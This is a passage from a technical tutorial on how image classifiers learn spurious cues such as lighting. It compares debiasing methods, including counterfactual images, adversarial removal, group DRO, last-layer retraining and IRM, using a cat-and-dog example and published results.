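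Inversion's failure is surprising, since it turns a dark cat into a bright one. The invented averages suggest a possible reason. Inverting a photograph subtracts each pixel from 255, so a cat at 20 moves to 235, but a dog at 130 moves only to 125. The cats are then either very dark or very bright and the dogs are in between, so brightness still identifies the species perfectly. The result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points over three runs.

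The random layer is harder to defeat in this way. Suppose the software first subtracts the overall average of 75, which puts the cats at −55 and the dogs at +55. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the filter only multiplies these values by a random weight, which changes at each step. A weight of −1 swaps the two classes, and a weight of 0.3 brings them closer together. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the network cannot tell the species from the sign of the result. The real filter also mixes colours and neighbouring pixels.

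The 84.4% calls for caution because "dark" and "bright" refer to the animal's fur, not to the light. A black cat in a sunny room is darker than its surroundings, while a cat photographed at night is dark along with everything else. It isn't clear whether a random filter disguises dark fur or dim light better.

The other reason is that they chose the learning rate and the number of pictures per step by accuracy on 1,000 validation pictures of dark dogs and bright cats. A student whose collection has complete correlation, with only dark cats and bright dogs, has no such pictures and might not find settings that work as well. The comparison between the ordinary network and the treatments is still reasonably fair, because they all had the same advantage.

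### Generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what a photograph would have looked like if one thing had been different. Multiplying the pixels of a dark photograph of a cat by 6.5 crudely approximates one, but it cannot add the hard shadow that the sun would have cast or restore detail in fur that the camera recorded as black. A generative model could in principle add both.

A lot depends on what data the generative model was trained on. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, trained theirs on the biased collection itself. The task was to diagnose fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, and they selected the images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis. At a bias of 0.95, for example, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women were ill. The generator then produced one altered image for every original, in proportions that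 balanced the collection, and they trained a classifier on both. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the classifier ranked an ill patient above a healthy one in an unbiased test, where guessing would score 50. The last column is for the version of the generator that used a causal graph.

| Bias in training | Originals only | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (none) | 91.4 | 91.6 |
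| 0.8 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 0.9 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| 0.95 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| 1 (complete correlation) | 50.3 | 52.7 |

The counterfactuals helped the classifier a little when 5% of the training images were exceptions to the correlation between lighting and class. When there were no exceptions, the classifier performed close to chance even with the counterfactuals. Nominally balancing the collection did not remove that correlation.

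The likely reason is that the generator, like the classifier, cannot separate lighting from species using the training images alone. A generator trained on the cat collection and asked for a bright cat may return a bright dog, a dark cat or something in between, and labelling that picture "cat" gives the classifier no useful information. Multiplying by 6.5 is cruder, but the person who wrote that instruction already knew that it changes the lighting and not the animal.

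The same paper shows how an edit can change properties it was meant to leave alone. It compares three ways to control the generator. One holds all other properties fixed, one lets associated properties change together, and one lets a change pass only from causes to effects. Altering the size of the lungs should not have affected the patient's apparent age, but it changed that age by 10.6 years on average in the version based on association and by less than 4 in the other two. For cats and dogs, a generator based on association would be the worst choice, because the dogs in the training set tend to be more brightly lit.

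Even the two better versions wrongly changed the diagnosis in about 30% of pictures when the lungs changed size. The causal version also needs the right graph. In an experiment with coloured digits, the causal version did no better than the worse of the two alternatives in each case when the graph's arrows were reversed.

When lighting and class are completely correlated, then, the knowledge of how to relight the images has to come from outside the collection. A model trained on other scenes, each photographed under several lights, could have learned how daylight changes the look of fur without relying on the student's cats. But if dogs were usually outdoors in its training photographs, it might introduce another correlation. One easy check is to show people a sample of the relit pictures without the originals and count how many cats they mistake for dogs.

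## Can a penalty during training make the network ignore brightness?

Instead of relighting the photographs or filtering them, one can leave them as they are and change the loss. Training then minimises

label loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures how much the network depends on brightness and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

### Removing brightness from the features

One way to measure the dependence is to see how well a second predictor can recover brightness from the network's internal values. Researchers call this adversarial removal, because it trains parts of one system towards opposing goals:

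1. The feature extractor turns the photograph into a list of numbers, the features.
2. The label predictor takes the features and answers "cat" or "dog". Its loss trains both the label predictor and the extractor in the ordinary way.
3. The brightness predictor takes the same features and estimates how bright the photograph was. Training makes this estimate as accurate as possible.
4. The brightness predictor's loss also produces a gradient for the extractor. Training reverses the sign of that gradient, so the extractor changes in the direction that makes brightness harder to predict.

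Suppose a small increase in one of the extractor's weights would lower the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the brightness predictor's loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would increase the weight. Reversing the sign of the brightness gradient penalizes better prediction of brightness, so the same increase would raise the combined loss at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and training decreases the weight. If the reversed gradient counted only a tenth as much, the penalty would be 0.05, less than the 0.2 reduction in label loss, and training would still increase the weight.

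Kim and colleagues derive their version from mutual information. If Z stands for the features and B for brightness, the penalty is

I(B; Z) = H(B) − H(B | Z),

where H(B) is the uncertainty about brightness before seeing the features and H(B | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The photographs fix H(B), so the extractor can lower the penalty only by raising H(B | Z). That quantity is intractable for a real network, so the method estimates it from the brightness predictor's own uncertainty. As well as reversing the gradient, the full method trains the extractor to make the brightness predictor spread its probability over many possible answers.

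In their account, the network first learns to classify by the biased feature, and the brightness predictor then learns to detect that feature. The extractor begins to drop it only after that. By the end, the brightness predictor does badly, which they attribute to the features no longer containing brightness information, but a predictor that is too small or badly trained would also do badly. To tell these cases apart, one can freeze the extractor and train a new, larger brightness predictor on its output.

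### Bright dogs, dark cats and greyscale

Kim and colleagues tried this on the cat and dog pictures they sorted by colour. They trained on bright dogs and dark cats, tested on dark dogs and bright cats, and then swapped the two sets. The confusion loss in the table is an earlier method that pushes the brightness predictor's outputs towards an even spread.

| Method | Trained on bright dogs and dark cats, tested on the reverse | Trained on dark dogs and bright cats, tested on the reverse |
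|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Pictures turned grey | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Reversed gradient alone | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Confusion loss alone | 85.3% | 78.1% |
| Confusion loss and reversed gradient | 89.4% | 86.1% |
| Full method | 90.3% | 87.3% |

The full method removed more than half of the errors in both directions. Older techniques can achieve most of that gain, since the confusion loss combined with the reversed gradient came within about a point of the full method.

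Turning the pictures grey improved the result in the first column by 8.7 points, which suggests that hue was part of the cue, but the network remained biased. Kim and colleagues point out that they had sorted the animals into bright and dark, and a black cat is still dark in a grey picture. Greyscale would probably help less in our example, because dimming a room changes brightness far more than hue.

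As in the random-filter experiment on the same pictures, "bright" here describes the animal's fur, not the lighting. The researchers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which they note made even the ordinary network perform well. The ordinary network scored 75% on the reversed pictures, so it was already using a good deal of shape.

### Independence given the label

Reimers and colleagues argue that adversarial removal usually penalizes the wrong thing. In the collection with 950 dark cats, 50 bright cats, 950 bright dogs and 50 dark dogs, 95% of the photographs that a perfect classifier labels "cat" are dark, even if it uses only the shape of the head. A brightness predictor that received only the classifier's output would therefore be 95% accurate, and the penalty would heavily penalize a network that ignores brightness completely.

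They propose requiring the features to be independent of brightness within each class instead. A perfect classifier gives the same answer for the 950 dark cats and the 50 bright ones, so its answer gives no further information about brightness within that class. The same holds for the dogs. In symbols, they replace the usual requirement Z ⊥ B, where Z is the features and B is brightness, with Z ⊥ B | L, which requires independence given the label L.

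Their theorem states that the best possible classifier satisfies the second condition and violates the first. They prove it for the case in which every relationship is linear. Let S be the true signal, such as head shape. The label is L = cS, and brightness in the biased collection is B = aS + noise, where the noise is unrelated to S and a measures the bias. The best classifier recovers the label exactly, so its output is also cS. Its covariance with brightness is

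c × a × Var(S),

which is zero only if the collection is unbiased, the signal never varies or the label does not depend on it. To test the second condition, subtract from the output whatever the label can explain. Since the output equals the label, nothing is left, and the remaining covariance is zero.

The first condition can greatly reduce accuracy on the training collection. Suppose a classifier's answers are fully independent of brightness in the collection above, so it answers "cat" for the same share q of dark and bright photographs. Among the dark photographs, 5% are dogs, so at most q + 0.05 of the answers can be right. Among the bright ones, 5% are cats, so at most 1.05 − q can be right. The average is 0.55 whatever the value of q. Full independence therefore limits accuracy on the collection to 55%, and in general to 1.5 − p when a share p of the photographs is aligned. A classifier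 that uses only head shape cannot reach 55% while meeting this condition. If it answers "cat" more often for cats than for dogs, it also answers "cat" more often for dark photographs than for bright ones, so it can meet the condition only by guessing.

In practice λ is finite, and training settles on a compromise that can still reduce accuracy, as Reimers and colleagues found with the same cat and dog pictures. They made eleven training sets of 2,469 images each, in which the share of dark dogs and light cats rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each set because ImageNet already contains several thousand pictures of dogs. They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is large when photographs with similar features also tend to have similar brightness. The table shows accuracy on their unbiased test set, averaged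 over three runs.

| Conflicting images in training | Ordinary training | Penalty for any dependence | Penalty for dependence within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |

The comparison between the two penalties supports the theorem. With 10% or 20% conflicting images, the usual penalty did worse than no penalty, and the conditional penalty did about four points better than the usual one. But the conditional penalty beat ordinary training by only 0.1 points at 10% and one point at 20%. Replacing about 250 aligned images with conflicting ones raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 62.7% to 80.0%, far more than any penalty did.

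The conditional penalty also did not fully produce the intended independence. When 20% or fewer of the training images were conflicting, two statistical tests still showed that the network's answers depended on fur colour in all three runs.

The 62.7% may also overstate how well the network learned to tell cats from dogs. Reimers and colleagues set aside a fifth of each combination of species and fur for testing. If that preserved the proportions of the full collection, about 60% of the test pictures showed light dogs or dark cats, and the brightness rule alone would have scored the same. The network probably did learn something about shape, because it reached 61.2% in the mirror-image case, where it trained only on dark dogs and light cats and the corresponding rule would have scored about 40%.

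### When brightness and the label coincide

With 0% conflicting images, the conditional penalty did nothing useful. To see why, suppose brightness has only two values, dark and bright, and every cat in the training set is dark and every dog is bright. Then brightness B and class label L determine each other exactly.

- If the features are independent of B, they are independent of L. They contain no information about the species, and no label predictor can do better than guessing on such a collection.
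- Once the label is known, brightness is known too and has no variation left for the features to depend on. Every network satisfies Z ⊥ B | L, including one that measures only brightness, so the conditional penalty is zero for all of them.

The first penalty therefore penalizes the head-shape rule exactly as much as the brightness rule, and the second penalizes neither. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that fur colour and label are indistinguishable in the two extreme training sets. With those sets, their method scored 1.2 points lower than ordinary training in one case and 0.4 points higher in the other, about what one would expect from a penalty with no systematic effect.

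Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, prove the first of these results and extend it to incomplete correlations. In the notation used here, their inequality is

I(Z; L) ≤ I(Z; B) + H(L | B).

The left side is the amount of information the features carry about the species. The right side is the amount they carry about brightness, plus the uncertainty about the species that remains once brightness is known. The inequality holds because the features cannot carry more information about the species alone than about the species and brightness together, which is I(Z; B) + I(Z; L | B). The last term cannot exceed H(L | B), because the features cannot remove more uncertainty about the species than remains once brightness is known.

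With 95% aligned photographs, H(L | B) is 0.29 bit, so features with no information about brightness can contain at most 0.29 of the 1 bit needed to identify the species. The limit is 0.08 bit with 99% aligned and zero with complete correlation.

Li and colleagues also looked for this decline in experiments, using digits with a typical colour for each class. Earlier researchers, including Kim and colleagues, had tested only digits whose colours varied noticeably from the typical one, with a variance between 0.02 and 0.05. When Li and colleagues reduced the variance below 0.02, the advantage of every existing method they tried shrank until its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. Their own method, which filters out colour before classification, kept its advantage at lower variances, but it avoided the breakdown entirely only when they also trained the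 filter on a wider range of images than the biased collection.

The derivation assumes that brightness has only two values. If we measure it more finely, it can vary within a class, and the conditional penalty can then have an effect. In another experiment, Reimers and colleagues generated tiny pictures of crosses and squares, and in training every cross was green and every square was violet. Their bias variable was the average colour of each picture, which varied a little within each class. On pictures whose colour was independent of shape, ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy, and three versions of the conditional penalty reached 84.0% to 85.4%.

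The improvement is not guaranteed. A network could satisfy the conditional penalty perfectly by switching from "cross" to "square" at a colour halfway between green and violet and ignoring all variation within each class. The derivative penalty in the previous section had the same weakness. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers chose their settings with the help of pictures that broke the correlation, and they observe that this choice influenced whether the network used colour or shape in the first place.

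### Why did Kim's network improve?

In the training set, every dog was bright and every cat was dark. By the derivation above, a penalty that removed all information about fur brightness would also have removed all information about species. Instead, accuracy on the reversed pictures rose from 75.0% to 90.3%. Two features of the experiment could explain the rise, but this is an inference because nobody has tested them separately.

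The more obvious one is pretraining. A network that has learned to classify ImageNet has features for heads, ears and muzzles before it sees the biased pictures, so the penalty only has to make the label predictor rely on a different set of existing features. On test pictures without the bias, Kim and colleagues' ordinary network agreed with their reference labels 92.5% of the time, while Reimers and colleagues' ordinary network, trained from scratch, scored 62.7%. Pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kim and colleagues also had four times as many training images, and their reference labels came from another network.

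But pretraining does not change the inequality. Features that identify the species in every training picture also reveal whether the fur is dark, however the network learned them. So the features in this experiment cannot have been independent of fur colour on the training set.

The way Kim and colleagues coded brightness may resolve the difficulty. They shrank each picture, sorted the pixel colours into eight levels and trained their brightness predictor to recover those levels rather than a single dark-or-bright label. Suppose the eight levels are equally common at some pixel, with the four darkest occurring only in pictures of cats and the four brightest only in pictures of dogs. A feature that records the colour gives 3 bits of information about the level, while a feature that records the species gives only 1, because it narrows eight levels to four. Both features identify the species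 perfectly, but the penalty on the colour feature is three times as large.

This would push the network away from detailed colour without forcing it to discard the label. It would still allow the crudest shortcut, since a feature that records only whether an image is in the darker or brighter half also reveals 1 bit. The penalty does not favour either that feature or head shape, and pretraining may have determined which one the network used. Repeating the experiment with a network trained from scratch on the same eight levels, and again with a pretrained network and a two-valued label, would show how much the penalty and pretraining each contribute.

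If this explanation is right, the student with 1,000 dark cats should start from a network pretrained on varied photographs and should not reduce brightness to two values.

### Telling the network where to look

Another family of penalties is based on the importance maps used earlier as heat maps. Someone draws a box or an outline around the animal, and the penalty grows with the importance the map gives to pixels outside it. Training can adjust the network's weights to reduce this penalty because one can usually compute how the map would change with the weights.

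Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several such penalties. One of them adds up the squared importance of every pixel outside the box. Another, which they call the Energy loss, uses the fraction

positive importance inside the box / positive importance in the whole picture

and trains the network to make it as large as possible. The Energy loss does not require importance to be spread evenly over the box, so the network is free to use only the parts of the box that show the animal. It worked almost as well when they enlarged the boxes by half.

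They tested it on Waterbirds-100, a version of the bird photographs in which every training picture of a waterbird has a water background and every landbird has a land background. They drew boxes on only 1% of the training pictures. With a pretrained network, accuracy on waterbirds against land backgrounds rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. Because background and class always matched in training, the boxes supplied information missing from the labels, namely that the answer should depend on the bird's part of the picture.

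For lighting, that information is of little use, because the animal's own pixels are dark too. Take a classifier that averages the brightness of the n pixels inside the box M:

score for "dog" = (k / n) × Σ xᵢ − c, summed over the pixels i in M.

Changing a pixel outside the box doesn't affect this score, so the penalty on outside importance is zero. All the positive importance lies inside the box, so the Energy fraction is 1, its best possible value. Yet the classifier measures only brightness and fails on every bright cat. A real network could come close to this rule by averaging the middle of the frame, where the animal usually is. Replacing the box with an exact outline doesn't help, because the fur inside the outline is as dark as the rest of the photograph.

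A mask specifies which pixels the network may use, but the prior about lighting concerns which property of those pixels it may use. To express this prior, a penalty has to be defined in terms of a change in lighting, as the derivative penalty of Simard and colleagues was. A mask would still be useful if the dark photographs also had a telltale lamp or sofa in the background.

### Pairs of photographs and corrective steps

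*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses examples to specify the invariance. The method needs a small number of pairs with the same content but different values of the spurious feature. For the cat collection, a pair would be a dark image of a cat and a brightened copy of it.

Both pictures go through the network, and the method compares how much each internal feature contributes to the scores for "cat" and "dog". The distance between the two sets of contributions is the alignment loss. This is close to Abu-Mostafa's hint error, but it compares contributions inside the network instead of the network's answers. A network could make the distance zero by responding identically to every picture, so a second term penalises it when animals of different classes produce contributions that are too similar.

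The main novelty is how training uses this loss. Each round has two steps. The first changes the weights to reduce the disagreement within the pairs. The second reduces the ordinary label loss, but if the network still gives the two members of a pair different answers too often, the method shrinks this step's gradient to a fixed fraction α of the first's.

The size limit ensures that learning the labels cannot undo the correction. If α is 0.1 and the label gradient points directly opposite to the corrective one, nine tenths of the correction remains. Surner and colleagues use this to prove that the corrective loss keeps falling while the disagreement is too high, as long as the steps are small. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, with a single valley, which is not true of neural networks.

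Their test on Waterbirds-100 used 124 pairs, made by pasting birds onto the other background. That is 2.6% of the number of training pictures.

| Training on Waterbirds-100 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.9% |
| Label and alignment losses without the size limit | 33.1% |
| Full method, 40 pairs | 83.9% |
| Full method, 124 pairs | 86.3% |
| Full method, 1,208 pairs | 87.0% |

The second row suggests that training may never reach the head-shape rule when the label loss strongly favours the shortcut at the start. The simple argument for hints, that even a small penalty for disagreement favours that rule, does not account for this. Surner and colleagues similarly argue that simply adding the losses does not give the invariance enough priority over a strong spurious signal.

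The method scored 72.8% on digits coloured red or green, with the colours mostly reversed between training and test, compared with 16.1% for ordinary training. A network given grey digits scored 73.1%, and mislabelled examples limited any method to 75%. This setting was easier than the cat collection because the training digits included exceptions to the colour pattern and the researchers tuned the method on a held-out part of the reversed data. The Waterbirds network, like that of Kim and colleagues, had been pretrained on ImageNet.

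The pairs determine what the network learns to ignore, so poor pairs can teach it to ignore the wrong things. For photographs of celebrities, Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change each person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour, but the edits sometimes changed other things too. Worst-group accuracy in recognising blond hair rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, while a method that used group labels reached 88.9%. Changing a photograph's brightness is much easier than changing a person's apparent gender, so 124 relit photographs of cats and dogs would be easy to make. They would have the same defects as other relit photographs, though, and nobody appears to have tested the method on lighting.

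When the batches of pairs are as large as the batches of ordinary pictures, training takes about three times as much computation as usual. Using a quarter as many pairs per batch reduced this to about one and a half times the usual amount, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Noise on the suspicious numbers

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to do without pairs. Their method first uses a variational autoencoder, as Müller and colleagues did, to reduce each picture to a few numbers. It then calculates how strongly each number correlates with the label and treats a strong correlation as a sign of a shortcut.

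During training, the method adds random noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label. The classifier is trained to give the right answer despite the noise, and nearly the same answer with and without it. Numbers that the noise changes a lot are unreliable for both purposes, so the classifier learns to rely more on the others. The method adds no noise at test time.

For small amounts of noise, Pal and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty of the form

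α² × Σ vⱼ² × (rate of change of the output with number j)²,

together with a term for the curvature of the output. Here vⱼ is the correlation of number j with the label and α is the overall strength of the noise. The table of all these rates of change is the Jacobian, so the method is a targeted Jacobian regularisation. In their coloured digits, the number that encoded colour had a correlation of about 0.72. A number with a correlation of 0.1 would receive a penalty about 52 times weaker.

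In tests of the method, the training data contained no conflicting examples. For the coloured digits, the table gives accuracy with the colours mostly reversed, and for the photographs it gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| Celebrities, blond hair | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Celebrities, attractiveness | 15.3% | 61.0% |
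| Waterbirds | 23.9% | 31.0% |

The digits suit the method unusually well. A quarter of the labels did not match the digit's shape, but every training label matched its colour, so colour predicted the labels better than shape did. Adding equal noise to all the numbers did not help, and neither did targeted noise when the autoencoder failed to separate colour from shape. Pal and colleagues attribute the weak result on Waterbirds to poor separation, since the shortcut there is a complicated background spread over the picture.

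This method relies on the general prior that a shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the core features do, not on specific knowledge that lighting is irrelevant to species. In the cat collection, brightness and a perfect measure of head shape would correlate equally well with the label. But the method evaluates each of the autoencoder's numbers separately. A single number can record average brightness, while head shape would probably be spread over several, each with a weaker correlation. Brightness might therefore suit this method better than the Waterbirds backgrounds did.

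Someone who knows that lighting is irrelevant could also inspect the numbers, as Müller and colleagues did, and add noise to whichever one changes the light. But if lighting and class are completely correlated, that number may also encode the cat's shape, and the noise would then hide the cat as well.

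## What can be done with exceptions, several sources or unlabelled photographs?

A few photographs that break the pattern make the problem much easier. In the collection with 950 dark and 50 bright photographs of cats, and 950 bright and 50 dark photographs of dogs, nobody has to relight a picture of a cat, because 50 real photographs already show cats in good light. The model can learn from the exceptions how cats look in bright light and how dogs look in dim light, so the domain prior only has to identify lighting as the spurious feature.

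### Giving the exceptions more weight

The simplest method weights each photograph so that the four groups count equally in the loss. If the collection has n photographs, of which n_g belong to group g, each photograph in that group gets the weight

n / (4 × n_g).

This gives a weight of 2,000 / (4 × 950) = 0.53 to each dark cat or bright dog and 2,000 / (4 × 50) = 10 to each exception. In the two-weight classifier, the first training step on this collection followed the average point (2.7, 1). With the photographs reweighted this way, the average is (0, 1), so the lighting weight stays at zero and only the shape weight grows.

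The cost is precision. A weighted average that depends heavily on 100 photographs varies more from one collection to the next than a plain average over 2,000. If the loss varies equally within every group, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average over

(Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / (1,900 × 0.53² + 100 × 10²) ≈ 380 photographs.

In general, this number is 4p(1 − p)n, where p is the aligned share, so it is a little less than four times the number of exceptions. Increasing the aligned photographs from 1,900 to 20,000 would raise it only from 380 to 398, while finding another 100 exceptions would raise it to 724. Under complete correlation there are no exceptions to reweight, so the number is zero.

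Another option is to discard 900 dark cats and 900 bright dogs and train on the remaining 200 photographs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites earlier work in which both reweighting and discarding were competitive with more complex methods after careful tuning.

All of this requires knowing which group each photograph belongs to. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) states that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible. Lighting is easier to label than most features, because a short program can sort 2,000 photographs by brightness. The program will make some mistakes, since a black dog on a sunny lawn can have the same average brightness as a white cat in a dim room.

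### Training for the worst group

The weight of 10 depends on how many bright cats there are, not on how hard they are to classify. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the losses instead, by minimising the worst-group loss (the largest L(g)) rather than the average.

Suppose partway through training the loss is 0.1 for both dark cats and bright dogs, 0.5 for dark dogs and 0.9 for bright cats. Reweighting still gives each group a quarter of the total weight. Group DRO concentrates on the bright cats until their loss falls to that of the dark dogs. Lowering the highest group loss also protects against any change in the mix of groups, because no mixture of the four can have a higher average loss than the worst group.

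Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method often fails with large networks. Such a network can fit every training photograph, memorising the exceptions if necessary, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups. Minimising the largest loss is then almost the same as minimising the average. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy they reported on Waterbirds and on the CelebA celebrity photographs, where gender is a spurious cue to hair colour.

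| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than ordinary training at standard settings. That is true on CelebA, but group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

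The penalty and the early stop both prevent the network from fitting everything, so some training photographs stay misclassified. Ordinary training gives up accuracy on the rare group. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got 35.7% of the worst group right even in the training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Someone who knew that shortcuts involve overfitting and added a stronger penalty without the group objective would have made the network worse.

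Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the same Waterbirds experiment, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to be tuned. For the cats, this adds 0.03C to the dark group and 0.14C to the bright one, so training has to reduce the loss on bright cats further to compensate.

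### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, as the two-weight classifier does. If the network has already learned the shape of the head, only those final weights need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. The retraining is logistic regression and takes only minutes, even for large networks.

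The balanced set can come from outside the original collection. The student with 1,000 dark photographs of cats and 1,000 bright photographs of dogs could photograph a few dozen more animals in each of the four combinations of species and lighting, then retrain the last layer on the new photographs. This will work only if the network has already learned something about head shape, either from the original collection or from earlier training.

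To test whether such features survive, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of aligned pictures. They then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on the same kind of pictures with a plain grey background.

| Aligned share in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
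| 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. A picture's scores were also close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone, which is how the two-weight classifier combines lighting and shape. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the features for birds.

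A harder test used artificial images with an easy digit in the top half and a more difficult picture below. When the two were completely correlated in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Logistic regression on their internal features could still identify the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. For photographs of cars and trucks, Kirichenko and colleagues report high accuracy only when the training set had some exceptions to the correlation. A cat's head is probably more like a truck than a digit in this respect, so the student would do better to start from a pretrained network.

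### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Group DRO and last-layer retraining were the standard methods for several years, but both require group labels. Recent methods are designed to find the exceptions automatically, which helps when the cue is harder to measure than brightness, such as shadow direction.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for photographs that lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to the average of their own. If lighting is recorded as 3 or −3 and shape as 1 or −1, the 1,000 cats average (2.7, 1) and the 1,000 dogs average (−2.7, −1). A bright cat is at (−3, 1). Its squared distance is 5.7² = 32.5 from the cat average but only 0.3² + 2² = 4.1 from the dog average, so the method marks it as an exception.

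Next, the method averages the two groups of cats with equal weight. The aligned cats at (3, 1) and the exceptions at (−3, 1) average to (0, 1), so lighting cancels out. The method then learns how much to stretch or shrink each feature so that all the cats move towards this point and all the dogs towards (0, −1). In this example, it would shrink lighting to zero and leave shape unchanged. Finally, it retrains the classifier on equal numbers of exceptions and other photographs.

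The exceptions stand out only if the shortcut is strong. If B is the size of the lighting number relative to the shape number, Li and colleagues prove that the sorting works in their simple model when

(2p − 1) × B² > 1.

For the cats, this is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the features were equally large, it would be 0.9, and the method would miss the bright cats.

Another approach is to generate more images like the rare photographs. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) group the training images by their features in a pretrained network, then fine-tune an image generator to produce pictures from each cluster. They add extra pictures from the small clusters to the training set and retrain the classifier's last layer on a separate, balanced set of generated pictures. A small cluster may not reflect lighting, however, since it might consist of cats seen from behind rather than brightly lit cats.

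Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select photographs instead of making new ones. They train one network while repeatedly giving more weight to the photographs it already classifies easily, so it learns the shortcut. They train a second network to correct the first, which pushes the second towards the core feature. They then keep the photographs on which the first network did badly, fill the remaining places with others, and train an ordinary network on this selection. Their standard selection is a tenth of the data. In the cat collection that would be 200 photographs, ideally all 100 exceptions and 100 of the rest.

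The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three rows come from the comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO (2019) | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (2022) | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Cancelling the strong feature (2025) | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
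| Generated pictures (2026) | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Selected tenth of the data (2026) | None | 91.9% | Not reported |

Methods without group labels nearly match those that use them on Waterbirds, but are still three to five points behind on CelebA. Differences of a point or two between papers mean little, because even the results of ordinary training vary more than that. Fazla and Hashemi's version of ordinary training, which balances the two classes, scored 81.2% on Waterbirds.

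Balance seems to account for most of what the selected tenth achieves on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi used group labels to choose a random balanced tenth of the dataset, and a model trained on it reached 92.7%. The student can find the bright cats by measuring brightness, so would gain little from a second network that looks for them.

The description "no group labels" can also be misleading, because a method may train without them but use them to choose its settings. Just Train Twice, a well-known method, trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the photographs the network got wrong. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, it reached 81.1% on CelebA when validation group labels were used to choose its settings and 40.6% when they weren't, which is lower than ordinary training.

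Validation sets with plenty of exceptions make these methods look easier to tune than they would be in practice. If the student held out a fifth of the collection for validation, that fifth would contain only ten bright cats, and misclassifying one would lower the group's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Delzer and Bender tested several methods with so few exceptions and found that the choice of settings became unreliable. A tool that groups photographs by clustering their heat maps also performed poorly when exceptions were very rare.

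The most consistent method in their tests adds counterfactual pictures to the training set, much like the relit photographs discussed earlier. Bender also helped develop that method, so the comparison is not fully independent on this point.

When lighting and class are completely correlated, there are no exceptions for the three recent methods to find. Every cat is dark and so close to the cat average, no cluster consists of bright cats, and a network that has learned the shortcut classifies every photograph correctly.

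### Several sources with different correlations

Suppose the photographs come from two animal shelters that each have both cats and dogs. In the first shelter 95% of the photographs are aligned, and in the second 75%. The odds that a dark photograph shows a cat are therefore 19 to 1 in the first shelter and 3 to 1 in the second, while a cat-shaped head should be equally good evidence in both. Someone who knows only which shelter each photograph came from could notice that brightness is the less stable feature.

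Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to find features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one for every source. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so the usual version adds a penalty to the loss. To calculate the penalty, this version multiplies all the network's scores by a number w and measures how fast each source's loss changes with w, at w = 1. The rate is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that source. The penalty is the sum of the squared rates.

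Take a rule that uses only brightness and gives a dark photograph a score of s and a bright one −s. In a source with aligned share p, the rate of change is

s × (σ(s) − p), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

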